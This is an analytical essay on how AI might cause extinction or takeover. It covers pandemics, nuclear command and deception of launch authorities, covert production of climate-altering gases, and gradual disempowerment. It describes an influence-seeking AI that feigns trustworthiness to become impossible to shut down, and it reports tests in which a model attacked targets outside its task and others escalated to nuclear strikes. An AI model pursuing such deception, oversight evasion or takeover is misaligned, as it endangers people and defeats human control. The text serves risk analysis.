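The share of people infected, *r*, is about 94 percent when the reproduction number *R* is 3, and about 58 percent when *R* is 1.5. Even if the disease killed everyone it infected, about 490 million people would survive in the first case and 3.4 billion in the second. These survivor counts are probably too low for a natural outbreak, because the model leaves out isolated communities and anything people do once they notice the disease. They may be too high for an attack by an agent that starts new outbreaks wherever the first ones fade.

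Buterin also wants continuous monitoring of the environment for previously unseen genetic sequences, because tests for known diseases would miss a new one. This would make it much harder for a disease to spread everywhere undetected, and would give isolated communities the warning they need. For treatment, he imagines a system that goes straight from discovering a pathogen to producing instructions for adjusting people's immune systems. He admits that his case for these measures does not cover every weapon in the scenario, and that some of the measures would be unrealistic to deploy quickly today, but he expects the rapid progress assumed in *AI 2027* to make that easier.

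Kokotajlo's main reply, that misaligned AIs would be building the defences and could sabotage them, applies to filters and medicines too. He also thinks protecting everyone is sometimes impractical. Societies deal with murder by catching murderers, since they can't put everybody in body armour, and he would likewise rather make sure the most powerful AIs are trustworthy. But this analogy is weaker for disease, because clean water protects whole cities from infections without anyone identifying a culprit, and clean air might do the same.

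In the same discussion, Yudkowsky questions whether people would bother. He points out that even Covid-19 did not lead governments to shut down research that makes pathogens more dangerous, or to invest heavily in defences before the next emergency. This is strong evidence against expecting such defences by default, but weaker evidence that they are unaffordable. A RAND report of August 2026 sets out nine strategies for reducing the danger. Axios' *A roadmap for safeguarding against AI bioweapons* (2026) summarises its view of AI-enabled biological weapons as "a potentially catastrophic yet manageable risk", provided that governments, scientists, health services and technology companies develop the safeguards.

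Kokotajlo and his co-authors were under pressure to keep the story in *AI 2027* short and simple, and he concedes that real events would probably be messier. This matters more for extinction than for takeover, because an AI could win a messy war and control the world while tens of millions of people were still alive. If its pathogen missed 1 percent of humanity, 82 million people would remain, many of them in hard-to-reach places and now on their guard. An AI that still depended on human technicians might even have to keep some people alive.

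## Nuclear command systems and climate-altering gases

Nuclear weapons already exist, so an AI would not need a laboratory or new science to use them. To cause human extinction, it would have to get them fired, and the resulting war would have to kill everyone. The first step depends on computer networks and military procedure, and the second on soot, crops and where people live.

### How nuclear command works

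Nuclear command, control and communications, or NC3, is the chain of people and machines that links the first sign of an attack to the crews who fire the weapons. Satellites and radars watch for missiles. Analysts judge whether a warning is real and pass it to national leaders, who decide what to do. Protected links carry any launch order to submarines, bombers and missile bases, along with codes that prove it is authorized. The weapons must fire if the leader orders it, even after an attack has destroyed most of the links, and must never fire without that order.

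In the United States, only the president can order a nuclear strike, but officers must authenticate the order and at least two people must act together to launch. An AI that broke into one officer's computer would still have to overcome both of these human checks.

Many command systems also run on networks with no connection to the internet, which removes the easiest way in. But Stuxnet, a computer worm discovered in 2010, damaged machines at an Iranian uranium enrichment plant whose control computers were offline. To do this, its makers, probably American and Israeli, needed detailed knowledge of the plant and some way to carry the worm inside.

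On 26 September 1983 the Soviet Union's satellite warning system reported five incoming American missiles. Stanislav Petrov, the officer on duty, correctly judged that it was a false alarm, partly because he expected a real first strike to involve far more than five. A system that launched missiles automatically on such a warning could have started a war by mistake.

### RAND's three routes to nuclear use

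As The Sociable summarises it, RAND's report considers three ways that AI might lead to the use of nuclear weapons:

- A government deliberately gives AI a role in its launch decisions. For RAND, this is how AI could bring about nuclear use in the near future.
- An AI deceives the people who have launch authority. "Soft" deception would use messages about an adversary to persuade them that a strike is necessary, and "hard" deception would feed them false signals or technical data.
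- An AI takes control without permission. RAND discusses this for a future in which nuclear safeguards are weak, and expects that the AI would work through computer networks and not through physical equipment.

A government might deliberately hand the decision to launch nuclear weapons to a machine to make its threats easier to believe. Leaders who threaten a nuclear strike may back down at the last moment, because carrying out the threat could get their own country destroyed. The political scientists Joshua Schwartz and Michael Horowitz tested whether automation makes such threats more convincing on more than 100 British members of parliament and over 1,000 members of the public, according to Fakti.bg's *Artificial intelligence can make nuclear threats more convincing*. The participants read a scenario in which Russia attacked Estonia and threatened to use nuclear weapons if NATO intervened.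 In one version people controlled the response, and in the other an automated system would react as soon as it detected the intervention. Automation made the public over 13 percent more likely to believe that Russia would use the weapons, and made the politicians about 9 percent more likely to favour abandoning Estonia's defence. Most participants did not change their minds, so the advantage is modest, and a state could get some of it by falsely claiming to have such a system.

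The Soviet Union did build something similar, called Perimeter or "Dead Hand", to guarantee retaliation if an attack killed its leaders. Under certain conditions it could pass launch authority to a lower-ranking operator, so a person still made the final decision.

It is uncertain how current AI models would behave with such authority, but some early results are discouraging. Researchers at King's College London had GPT-5.2, Claude Sonnet 4 and Gemini 3 Flash play the leaders of rival states in simulated crises. Computer Weekly's *AI chooses nuclear escalation in 95% of simulated crises* reports that Claude made limited "tactical" nuclear strikes in 86 percent of its games and GPT-5.2 in 79 percent. GPT-5.2 went on to all-out nuclear war in 14 percent of its games and Claude in none. No model chose to surrender or de-escalate, and GPT-5.2 became much more aggressive under a deadline. The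 article is inconsistent about the 95 percent figure, giving it both for games with nuclear strikes and for games with nuclear "signalling", which can include threats. The models were playing a game against one another, and nothing in it suggests that they wanted people dead. The result is a reason against letting such models make nuclear decisions or relying heavily on their advice, but it is not evidence that they would seek out nuclear weapons.

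An AI would not need access to nuclear weapons to deceive a leader into launching them. The Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* reports that many experts, including former military officials, fear that false or corrupted data could "poison" decision systems and lead to a hasty launch. The AI would have to make its false evidence consistent across separate sources. If satellites reported missiles but radars detected none, operators would have good reason to doubt the satellites. Weaker evidence might be enough during a real crisis, when leaders may already expect an attack.

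The New Republic's *The AI Ghost in the Nuclear War Machine* describes a related danger. American forces are building AI into systems that predict when an enemy is about to launch, and into efforts to disable missiles on the ground, an approach officers call "left of launch". The article argues that this could lead a government to strike first based on a prediction. No missile would be in the air yet, so radar could not show that the prediction was wrong.

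RAND "could find no plausible way for AI to overcome existing constraints to cause extinction" with nuclear weapons. Those constraints could weaken if governments automated more of their command systems. The finding also concerns only extinction, so it would still be correct if an AI started a war that killed a billion people.

### Promises to keep humans in control

In November 2024 China publicly agreed with the United States that humans must keep control of nuclear weapons. The defence analysts Scharre and Depp (2026), in *Nuclear Stability in the Age of AI*, call this a valuable first step. They say that AI in nuclear operations is currently a low priority for the Pentagon, which is more interested in using it for planning, intelligence and office work but continues to bring AI into the cybersecurity of nuclear command, control and communications (NC3).

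On 1 December 2025 the UN General Assembly voted 118 to 9, with 44 abstentions, for a resolution demanding that "human control and oversight" continue over nuclear command systems, including those that use AI. The United Nations lists Russia, the United States, the United Kingdom, France, Israel and North Korea among the nine opponents. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* notes that every nuclear power either opposed the resolution or abstained, so the other three, China, India and Pakistan, must have abstained. The votes show that the nuclear-armed states were unwilling to accept this text, but not that the opponents want machines to launch their weapons, since the United States had accepted the principle of human control with China a year earlier. General Assembly resolutions are not legally binding.

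India told the General Assembly's disarmament committee in October 2026 that "the decision to use nuclear weapons should be taken by humans", according to News India Times' *India Pushes For "Human-in-the-Loop" AI Controls and Legal No-First-Use Pledges* (2026).

A stronger agreement seemed possible that autumn. Fakti.bg's *China, Russia and the US Discuss AI Restrictions on Nuclear Arsenals* relayed reports that the three countries were negotiating limits on AI in nuclear command before a summit in Shenzhen. Russia was the most cautious because formal restrictions might limit its military freedom. The leaders adopted a declaration on 19 November 2026, promising talks on reducing nuclear risks and repeating that "a nuclear war cannot be won and must never be fought". The passages quoted in Republic World's *Russia, China, US Adopt 'Declaration Towards Peace', Commit To Nuclear Risk Reduction*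 do not mention AI.

The next day the US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping had separately agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI. He described it as meaning that "no major military operation should be launched without a human being involved" (The Straits Times, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*). He did not mention nuclear weapons specifically, but any nuclear strike would surely count as a major operation. Russia, which has one of the two largest nuclear arsenals, was not part of this agreement.

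These promises mainly address the deliberate route. They offer much less protection against deception, because the person who gives the final order may be relying on an assessment that a machine wrote. An intercontinental missile takes about half an hour to arrive, which leaves a leader only minutes to question what the screens show. The promises are also hard to verify. Inspectors can count missiles, but they would need extraordinary access to find out how much of another country's warning software uses AI. *Nukes and AI*, a ChinaTalk discussion with two former American officials who worked on nuclear policy, also treats the agreement with China as only a starting point.

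### AI hacking results

Unauthorised control is the route on which AI has visibly progressed. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, ran a simulated test of an early version of GPT-6 Astra with OpenAI's cyber safeguards switched off. In 29.2 percent of runs, the model completed a supply-chain attack, reaching its targets by tampering with software or services they relied on. Nobody had asked it to do this, and the targets were outside the limits of its task. The older GPT-5.6 Sol did the same in 6.3 percent of runs, according to The Next Web's *GPT-6 Astra ran simulated supply-chain attacks in UK government tests* (September 2026).

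OpenAI had already named Astra its first model at the "Critical" level for cybersecurity in *Path to Astra* (September 2026). Under the company's 2025 framework, a model reaches this level if it can find and exploit unknown flaws in many well-defended real systems without human help, or if it can plan and carry out new kinds of attack on such systems when given only a general goal.

Both results show that general hacking ability has risen quickly, and the institute's test also shows that a model may attack targets it was never given. But neither test involved a nuclear command system. The institute's simulated network had a route from the model to its targets, which an isolated network is supposed to lack. Launch systems also use specialised equipment that, unlike most commercial software, outsiders cannot buy and practise on. And a model that got into the network would still have to produce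 a valid order and get human crews to carry it out.

The results are more worrying for the systems around the weapons. Warning centres buy software from contractors, and leaders read news and intelligence that pass through ordinary computers. An AI good at attacking suppliers might corrupt some of this information without reaching a launch network. RAND's routes therefore overlap, since hacking may be most useful for deceiving people.

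### What a nuclear war would do

Vermeer, writing in Scientific American, imagines an AI launching every one of the more than 12,000 warheads held by the nine nuclear powers. This is a generous assumption, because thousands of those warheads are retired and awaiting dismantlement. He argues that the war would be cataclysmic but would probably leave survivors, because people are too numerous and dispersed for explosions to reach them all, there are too few warheads to irradiate all usable farmland, and the fires would produce less ash than the asteroid impact that killed the dinosaurs.

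Some arithmetic supports his point about farmland. Crops and pasture cover about 48 million square kilometres, which is 4,000 square kilometres for each of 12,000 warheads, or about two and a half times the area of Greater London. Most of the danger from fallout also fades fairly quickly. By a common rule of thumb, radiation from fresh fallout drops to a tenth after seven hours and to a hundredth after two days. Some contamination lasts for decades and would cause cancers, but people with no alternative could still eat food grown on land that is unsafe by peacetime standards.

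The effect on sunlight is more dangerous. Burning cities would send up soot, which absorbs sunlight. If enough soot reached the stratosphere, the dry layer of air above the clouds, rain could not wash it out and it would spread around the world. The ground would become colder and darker, perhaps for years. This is called nuclear winter, and it could cause people to starve even in countries that were not bombed.

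The best-known estimate of the famine comes from Xia, Robock and colleagues (2022), in *Global food insecurity and famine*. They modeled six wars that put between 5 and 150 million tonnes of soot into the atmosphere. They used climate simulations to estimate the effect on crops and fish, then compared the remaining food with what people need to stay alive. They estimated that more than 2 billion people could die after a war between India and Pakistan, and more than 5 billion after one between the United States and Russia. In the larger war, average calorie production fell by 90 percent around four years after the attack, according to Common Dreams' *Full Scale Nuclear War Between US and Russia* (2022). Wasting less food would help only a little.

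The estimate depends on how people respond as well as on the weather. Xia and colleagues assume that countries stop trading food, which would be disastrous for countries that import most of their food. Researchers at ALLFED, an organisation that studies how to feed people after disasters, think that simple greenhouses, seaweed farming and moving cold-tolerant crops towards the equator could prevent much of the starvation. These plans need working factories, ships and governments, and a nuclear war might leave too few of them.

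*Adapting agriculture to climate catastrophes* (Shi et al., 2025) simulated maize production at more than 38,000 locations over the same range of soot. Annual production fell by about 7 percent in the smallest war and 80 percent in the largest. Damage to the ozone layer could later let in enough ultraviolet light to raise the largest loss to 87 percent. These results support the claim that so much soot would ruin harvests, but they are not independent evidence that a war would produce that much soot.

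### The dispute over soot

The amount of soot that reaches the stratosphere can be written as

*S* = *F* × *b* × *e* × (1 − *w*)

where *F* is the mass of fuel in the area on fire, *b* is the share that burns, *e* is the mass of soot from each tonne burned, and *w* is the share of the soot that rain removes on the way up. Errors in these quantities multiply. If rain removed 90 percent of the soot instead of 20 percent, for example, a war expected to produce 150 million tonnes would produce only about 19 million. Xia and colleagues estimate that about 900 million people would be left without food after a war that produced 16 million tonnes. So even a large correction might leave one of the worst disasters in history, though nowhere near extinction.

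In 2018 Reisner and colleagues at Los Alamos, an American nuclear weapons laboratory, argued in *Climate Impact of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* that earlier work had greatly overestimated the soot from a war between India and Pakistan. They simulated the fire from one explosion in detail and found that most of the soot stayed low enough for rain to remove it, and the effect on the climate was small. Robock and two co-authors replied that the team had chosen an area with too little to burn and had stopped the simulation too early. In 2020 Wagman and colleagues at Lawrence Livermore, another American weapons laboratory, found in *Examining the Climate Effects of a Regional Nuclear Weapons Exchange* that the result depended heavily on how much fuel the target contained. Fires with little fuel left the smoke low in the atmosphere, while very intense ones pushed it into the stratosphere,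 where it could affect the climate for years.

Real fires give each side some support. In 1991 Iraqi forces set fire to hundreds of oil wells in Kuwait, and a few scientists predicted serious cooling far beyond the region, but the smoke stayed low and the wider effect was slight. In 2017 smoke from Canadian forest fires entered the stratosphere, where sunlight warmed the soot and lifted it higher, and traces remained for about eight months. This shows that soot can rise as nuclear winter requires, although the fires put hundreds of times less soot into the stratosphere than the largest war that Xia and colleagues studied would. No one has observed a modern city burning after a nuclear attack, so this part of the dispute is unlikely to be settled soon.

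### Why billions of deaths may fall short of extinction

Even if Xia and colleagues are right about the soot, the largest war they modeled would not kill everyone. Scientific American's *Nuclear War Could Spark Global Famine* gives the worst case as 5 billion people on the brink of death. Xia's study used the 2010 population of about 6.7 billion, so more than a billion people would still be alive. The same share of survivors in today's population would be about 1.7 billion.

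Those survivors would be more likely to be in the southern hemisphere, which has fewer likely targets, and on islands, which the sea keeps from cooling as much as the middle of a continent. Australia is one of the few countries that could still feed its people in the largest war studied. *Island Refuges for Surviving Nuclear Winter* (Boyd and Wilson, 2022) also lists New Zealand, Iceland, the Solomon Islands and Vanuatu among the islands most likely to keep producing enough food. Even a country whose farms and government stayed intact would lose most of its trade, including supplies of fuel and medicine, and could expect many refugees.

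More soot would make survival harder, but the comparison with the dinosaurs suggests how much more human extinction might take. Estimates of the soot from the asteroid's fires run from hundreds of millions of tonnes to more than 10 billion. The lowest are only a few times the largest figure Xia and colleagues used, so the margin may be smaller than Vermeer's comparison implies. But the impact also threw up enormous amounts of dust and sulphur, which blocked sunlight as well.

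In RAND's example of combining methods, quoted by The Sociable, a pathogen might not need to kill more than 99 percent of people if nuclear weapons then struck the remaining population centres. But one method can also make another less effective. A nuclear war would ground most of the aircraft that might carry a disease to remote places. It would probably also destroy the power grids and data centres the AI needs to keep running. Releasing the pathogen first would avoid only the aircraft problem.

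In *Yes RAND, AI Could Really Cause Human Extinction*, the Existential Risk Observatory gives examples of what an AI could do at its leisure once it had taken control. It could order one part of the population to kill another, as governments have done in past genocides, or give a small group a false reason to make weapons. This is a possible path to extinction, but almost all of the difficulty lies in the takeover that comes before it. An AI with that much control would have little need for a nuclear war, which would destroy much of what it controlled.

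### Greenhouse gases stronger than carbon dioxide

The RAND report calls climate-altering gases "a true extinction threat", a description it does not give to either of its other two cases. Industry can make some gases that trap far more heat per tonne than carbon dioxide and stay in the air for hundreds or thousands of years. Vermeer writes that a few hundred million tonnes of them would leave no part of the Earth habitable. He does not think ordinary warming would cause extinction, even if an AI accelerated it, because people could move to cooler places, including the poles.

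The figure of 300 million tonnes may be too low. That much of the most potent known gases would add roughly 6 or 7 watts of heating per square metre of the Earth's surface. Doubling the carbon dioxide in the air adds a little under 4 watts, which scientists expect to warm the planet by about 3°C in the long run. The stronger gases would therefore add about 5°C to existing warming. Sherwood and Huber (2010), in *An adaptability limit to climate change due to heat stress*, found that about 7°C of warming would make some regions too hot and humid at times for the human body to cool itself. Warming of 11 or 12°C would extend these conditions to most of the places where people now live, though the poles would still be cooler. A larger quantity of gas, or an unexpectedly strong response from the climate, could take the world past these limits. Warming of 5°C would be a catastrophe, but the tonnage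 alone is not enough to show that nowhere would be habitable.

A few hundred million tonnes is less than the world's annual output of plastic, as Vermeer points out, so the quantity is not physically absurd. Making that much gas would still require a large new industry, with raw materials, electricity, factories and thousands of workers or capable robots. Spread over 30 years, 300 million tonnes would be 10 million tonnes a year. A slow programme would lose little of its effect, since most of the first year's gas would still be in the air at the end, but it would have to avoid interference for decades.

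A release would also be hard to conceal, because scientists around the world regularly sample the air for industrial gases. In 2018 they reported that annual emissions of one banned gas had unexpectedly risen by about 13,000 tonnes since 2012. They later traced much of the increase to eastern China, and emissions fell. A release of 10 million tonnes a year would be more than 700 times as large as that increase, so scientists would almost certainly detect it much sooner with the same kind of monitoring.

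RAND also considered an AI that stockpiled the gas and released it all at once. Nobody would see the gas building up in the air beforehand, but the AI would have to hide hundreds of millions of tonnes in storage. If a stock of 300 million tonnes leaked only 0.1 percent a year, 300,000 tonnes would escape annually, over 20 times the increase that scientists noticed in 2018.

If people detected the release, they could close the factories, but they have no practical way to remove such a thinly spread gas from the atmosphere. They might cool the planet temporarily by adding reflective particles to the stratosphere, as large volcanic eruptions do. The oceans would also delay part of the warming for decades, giving people time to prepare. None of this would undo a very large release, so protection depends mostly on preventing it.

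RAND admits that "it is unclear how AI might be instrumental" here. A government could in principle build the same factories without AI. An AI might help by coordinating many companies that appear unrelated, or by falsifying their records, but it could not easily falsify air samples that independent laboratories collected.

RAND argues that extinction through climate-altering gases would have to be deliberate because the production would have to be hidden from human observers. This assumes that the observers could stop it. If AI systems already ran most of the world's industry and people could no longer overrule them, factories could produce the gases openly, whether or not the systems aimed to kill anyone.

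## Gradual economic and political influence

AI systems could come to run most of the world's industry without attacking anyone, because companies and governments gave them the work. This pathway needs no weapon at the start, and it may not need an agent that seeks power.

*Gradual Disempowerment*, a January 2025 paper by Jan Kulveit, David Duvenaud and others, argues that states and firms serve ordinary people partly because they need them. A firm needs workers and customers, and a state needs taxes, soldiers and enough consent to govern. A government that treats its people badly may face strikes, emigration or police who refuse to fire on a crowd. If AI can do the work and the policing, the government loses less by ignoring people. The paper also argues that making each AI system do what its designers intend would not be enough to prevent this.

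### A state that no longer needs its workers

In a hypothetical country, workers earn $600 billion a year and companies make $400 billion in profit. The government taxes both at 30 percent. AI then takes over most of the work, and the economy doubles in size.

| Billions of dollars a year | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Wages | 600 | 100 |
| Profits | 400 | 1,900 |
| Tax on wages | 180 | 30 |
| Tax on profits | 120 | 570 |
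| Total revenue | 300 | 600 |
| Wage tax lost if half of all work stops | 90 | 15 |

People in this country need not be poor, because the government could use its extra $300 billion of revenue to replace most of the $350 billion that workers have lost in take-home pay. But workers have also lost leverage. A year-long strike by half the workforce would once have cost the government at least 30 percent of its revenue, and more as profits fell, but would now cost it 2.5 percent.

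Workers' votes still count, as long as officials respect the result. But companies now pay 95 percent of the country's taxes, so ministers have good reason to listen when companies ask for fewer limits on AI. With fewer limits, more work moves to AI and wages fall again. Companies can spend some of their profits on AI-written news and entertainment, which influence what voters want. A government that uses AI for surveillance and policing has less to fear from protests, so it can let the payments to its citizens shrink.

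*Thoughts on Gradual Disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, praises its point that cultures have until now had to keep people productive, and therefore alive. A movement that persuaded a whole country to stop farming would have starved its followers. If machines grow the food and run the economy, ideas that are very bad for people could spread much further before anything stopped them.

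Countries with large oil and gas revenues are a partial test of whether a government will answer to its citizens when much of its income doesn't depend on their work. Qatar's government gets most of its money from gas and gives its citizens generous benefits but little say in who rules them. Norway was already a stable democracy when it found oil in 1969, and it has remained one. So a government with this kind of income can still answer to its citizens, at least if it did so beforehand. But most Norwegians still have jobs and pay tax on their wages, and Qatar relies on millions of foreign workers, so neither country shows what happens when a state needs hardly anyone's labour.

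Duvenaud, a computer scientist at the University of Toronto, expects politics in such a state to be unpleasant. In an interview with the career advice organisation 80,000 Hours, he suggests that people who live on a state income could get ahead only by persuading the government to give their group more, and that many would feel forced to become full-time activists.

### Measurable goals and weakened systems

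Paul Christiano described a slow loss of control in *What failure looks like* (2019). He begins by noting that some goals are much easier to measure than others. For example, a campaign can learn by trial and error how to persuade Bob to vote for Alice, but not whether voting for Alice would help create the kind of society Bob wants. Machine learning widens the gap between how well people can pursue the two kinds of goals, because it can try a huge number of strategies for reaching any goal that people can measure quickly.

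For example, a police force told to reduce complaints might begin by preventing crime and end by hiding its failures and intimidating people who complain. For a while, people would notice such problems and choose better measures. Eventually the system would become too complicated for them to repair, and they might never agree that anything had gone wrong, since many of them really would be getting richer. Christiano calls this "going out with a whimper".

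In his account, people lose control mainly because they no longer understand what is happening, while in Kulveit's they also have less to bargain with. Honest AI advisers would help with the first problem. They would do less for a worker who already understood the situation but had nothing the government needed.

In *Two Types of AI Existential Risk*, the philosopher Atoosa Kasirzadeh (2024) distinguishes two routes to an existential catastrophe. A decisive risk is the possibility of an abrupt, large-scale event that causes extinction or an unrecoverable decline. An accumulative risk comes from a series of smaller disruptions that gradually weaken society until a further event causes a collapse from which it can't recover. The Sable story describes a decisive risk. Her example of an accumulative risk is set in 2040, after automation has eliminated nearly 40 percent of the jobs that existed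 before 2025. Fake videos have ruined public debate, criminals use household devices to attack power grids, and people no longer trust their governments. None of these problems would end civilisation by itself, but together they leave it unable to cope with a shock it might once have survived.

Suppose a country's power grid can lose up to a fifth of its power stations without collapsing, and larger losses happen once a century. After years of neglect and cyberattacks, losing a twentieth of them is enough to cause a collapse, and losses that large happen once a decade. The annual chance of a collapse has risen from 1 percent to 10 percent, even though no attacker has become stronger. Analysts who only look for a sufficiently powerful attacker would miss this increase.

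Kasirzadeh's pathway ends in a collapse, but Kulveit's does not have to, because the economy could keep growing after people had lost their influence over it. A collapse, like a pandemic or a nuclear war, would probably leave survivors, so extinction would require something else to kill them.

### One agent that nobody can remove

A single agent could deliberately exploit the same trends. In the second half of his post, Christiano worries that training may produce systems that seek influence. Developers keep the systems that score well, and a system that wanted influence would try to score well so that people would use it. If developers gave more responsibility to systems that seemed trustworthy, the best strategy for such a system would be to seem trustworthy.

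Such a system might begin by doing accounts. It is cheap and accurate, so thousands of companies adopt it. Its owner becomes rich and follows its advice on which politicians to support, and ministries start using it to draft budgets. It doesn't need a legal right to hold office if a minister signs whatever it writes. After ten years somebody proposes switching it off, but wages and pensions in several countries would stop the next day, and the officials in charge of finding a replacement also rely on its advice.

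In this example people could still remove the system if they accepted the consequences, but later they might not be able to. Christiano imagines military leaders who give an order and find that nobody carries it out, because the institutions that would have obeyed now depend on automated systems. Any attempt to restore control would have to go through those institutions too. He thinks an open loss of control would most likely come during a war, a natural disaster or a serious cyberattack, when people were least able to recover. They might also get little warning, because if they dealt well with every small failure, they might never see a medium-sized one before a catastrophic one.

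An agent on this route could use ordinary business to acquire much of what the weapons pathways lack, including the robots it would need to survive without people. It also would not need to be as intelligent as an agent that had to invent a secret weapon, so the gradual pathway could be dangerous even if intelligence can do far less than the general claim implies.

But a slow plan is also risky for the agent. AI companies replace their leading models every few months, so an agent with a 20-year plan would have to survive many replacements or ensure that its successors shared its goals. It would also have to avoid suspicion throughout, and other AI systems might expose it. If it had a 5 percent chance of exposure each year, its chance of remaining hidden for 20 years would be about 36 percent. The true chance could be much higher, because most of what the agent did would be legal and investigators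 might find nothing to expose.

### The Dutch surrender of 1940

The Existential Risk Observatory argues, against RAND, that an AI could take control first and cause extinction later by any means. It bases this objection on how conquerors behave. They rarely kill everyone in the territory they want, but show enough strength to make further resistance seem pointless. The Observatory cites the German invasion of the Netherlands in May 1940, when a country of 9 million surrendered after the bombing of Rotterdam killed about 1,150 people, or about 0.013 percent of the population.

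The bombing was only one reason for the surrender. German troops had invaded four days earlier, landed by air near Rotterdam and The Hague, and were threatening to bomb Utrecht. More than 2,000 Dutch soldiers had also died, so the Observatory's figure leaves out most of the deaths.

Other countries suffered far more deaths without surrendering. German bombing killed about 43,000 British civilians between September 1940 and May 1941, roughly 0.09 percent of the population and seven times the share of the Dutch population killed in Rotterdam. Britain did not surrender, and no German army had crossed the Channel. The Soviet Union lost around 27 million people in the war, about one in seven, and won. The number of deaths is therefore a poor guide to when a country will surrender. Whether the attacker can occupy the country matters much more. An AI would start without an army, though it might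 gain one if governments automated theirs.

The Dutch also expected most people to survive the occupation. If people knew that an AI meant to kill them all, they would have no reason to surrender to it.

The occupation after the surrender gives the Observatory's argument better support. The occupiers used Dutch population registers and the help of Dutch officials to find the country's Jews, and murdered about 102,000 of roughly 140,000. Control of the country allowed killing on a scale that bombing could not have achieved. But the occupiers left most of the Dutch alive, because they wanted the country's labour and food, and because Nazi ideology treated most of its people as racial kin.

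So a ruler who controls people has the means to kill them but still needs a motive. Past conquerors spared their subjects partly because they needed workers, which an AI might not. An AI would also face no outside army like the Allied forces that liberated the Netherlands. But it would still have to want people dead, or want something they were using.

### Experiments on persuasion

An agent without an army has to get people to act for it, so its chances depend partly on how well it can persuade them. In *AI out-persuades expert humans in text-based dialogue*, Hackenburg, Wagner and colleagues (2026) ran four experiments in which AI systems competed with human persuaders, and analysed 18,978 conversations with 6,923 people.

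In the first three experiments, participants rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed with one of ten positions on British policy. Each then had a text conversation, typically about 14 minutes long, with a person or an AI that tried to increase their agreement, and rated the position again. The researchers didn't tell them which they had. A control group chatted with an AI about something unrelated to politics, and the table shows each group's effect compared with the control group.

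| Human persuaders | Their effect, in points | AI's lead over them, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary members of the public | 4.7 | 8.2 |
| Professional canvassers | 6.9 | 5.9 |
| Top performers in a persuasion tournament | 7.2 | 5.6 |
| Elite debaters | 8.3 | 4.6 |

The debaters included four world champions. They chose the policy positions, spent about eight paid hours on research and competed for prizes of up to £1,000. In a second round, 43 of them practised against the AI that had beaten them and could see what it would have said at any point in their earlier conversations. The AI still did better by 4.1 points. Among people who initially opposed a position, 48 percent supported it after talking to an AI, compared with 24 to 34 percent after talking to a human, depending on the group of persuaders.

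The AI's advantage seems to come from the amount of information it provides. It wrote an average of 294 words per reply in less than a second, while the debaters took about 95 seconds to write 54 words. When Hackenburg and colleagues limited the AI to human speed and length, its factual claims per conversation fell from about 37 to 12, and its lead over the coached debaters disappeared. Inaccurate claims were about as persuasive as accurate ones, and participants mostly could not tell them apart.

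This ability is less mysterious than the one Yudkowsky and Soares expect of a superintelligence. A debater who could type instantly and remember an encyclopedia might do equally well. But an AI can use the advantage on a much larger scale. Each canvasser had held about 10,000 conversations in their career, and 10,000 copies of a model could together hold that many in a quarter of an hour, if they could find enough people willing to talk.

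In the fourth experiment, participants could give any part of a £1 bonus to the charity Save the Children after talking to an AI or to a professional fundraiser. The AI increased the average donation by 21.3 pence, and the fundraisers increased it by 6.6 pence. This is weak evidence about whether an AI could recruit accomplices, because giving away part of a bonus is very different from betraying an employer or helping to sabotage a power station.

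Most of the effect on opinions also wore off. In September 2026, Hackenburg and colleagues surveyed 2,782 of the participants again, five to ten months after their conversations. The AI's effect had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9, and the human persuaders' effect from 7.3 points to 0.4. The remaining 0.4 points could easily have been chance. In the donation experiment, neither the AI nor the fundraisers had a detectable effect on a new donation about four and a half months later. The researchers don't know whether repeated conversations would make the effects last or add up.

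The experiments also did not include organised opposition. Participants heard one side, from a stranger, and nobody warned them or offered a rebuttal. In an election, the other party would reply, perhaps with its own AI, and voters would also listen to friends and journalists. If both sides had equally good AI, the advantage might largely cancel out. Hackenburg and colleagues point out that power could then pass to the companies that supply the models, because they decide which positions their models can be used to argue for.

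An agent that wanted political office could focus on influencing a few officials rather than millions of voters. Those officials might consult it every day for years and come to rely on its judgement. Nobody has tested this kind of influence in an experiment, and results from 14-minute chats with strangers are weak evidence about it.

### Whether people would resist

In *Why do we need social singularity*, Petr Jedlička (2026) of the Czech Academy of Sciences objects that accounts of gradual loss of control leave out the people who would fight it. He reads Kulveit and Kasirzadeh as describing only feedback loops that increase the danger. He expects some loops to reduce it, as people angered by job losses form unions and parties or sabotage machines. He imagines a conflict between "AI loyalists", whose livelihoods depend on the technology, and groups that it has left without work or influence.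 This conflict could begin before very advanced AI exists, because people would be reacting to what they expected it to do.

His historical examples are only partly reassuring. In 1811 and 1812, English textile workers known as Luddites broke machines that threatened their jobs. Parliament made machine-breaking punishable by death, the government sent thousands of troops, and the machines stayed in use. Industrial workers later won better pay and conditions, partly through strikes, which worked because factories needed their labour. American screenwriters won limits on the use of AI after a strike in 2023, when studios could not yet make their programmes without writers. So resistance is probably most effective while AI can't yet replace the people resisting. Kulveit and his co-authors expect automated security forces to hold back any later revolution.

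Jedlička also doubts that AI would spread in the same way everywhere. The European Union has stronger protections for workers than the United States, and the Chinese Communist Party keeps tight control of the economy. Some societies might therefore keep people in charge after others had stopped. Christiano had anticipated a version of this argument and replied that states that limited AI would quickly fall behind economically and militarily. Suppose that one country grows by 10 percent a year and an equally rich neighbour, which limits AI, grows by 2 percent. After 20 years the first economy is about four and a half times as large as the second. The second country would then be at a big military disadvantage, though a poorer country with nuclear weapons might still be able to deter an attack.

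Other critics doubt that powerful people would ever give their power away. Some researchers who discussed the paper online expect that humans will still own AI systems, know what the systems are doing and be able to change their instructions. Selfishness alone might then keep some people in charge. For example, a shareholder who learned from an honest AI adviser that a company was heading for disaster could vote to stop it.

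Defenders of the paper reply that AI systems will mostly serve firms and governments, which already do things that few of their members want. An oil company, for example, may keep drilling even if every shareholder worries about the climate. The critics' argument also assumes that the advisers are honest, so it depends on someone having solved alignment. Even honest advisers would protect their owners first. A world owned by a few thousand shareholders would still be under human control, but most people would have no more power than in the world Kulveit fears.

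### From lost influence to extinction

People could live without economic or political power for a very long time, so the argument must also explain why they would die. In one pathway Chin describes, AI takes people's jobs and they can no longer afford what they need to survive. Mowshowitz, in *The Risk of Gradual Disempowerment from AI*, thinks humans would be unlikely to survive for long once AIs controlled the future and a growing share of its resources. Kulveit and his co-authors more cautiously call extinction a plausible result, because a good life for everyone takes a large amount of the world's resources.

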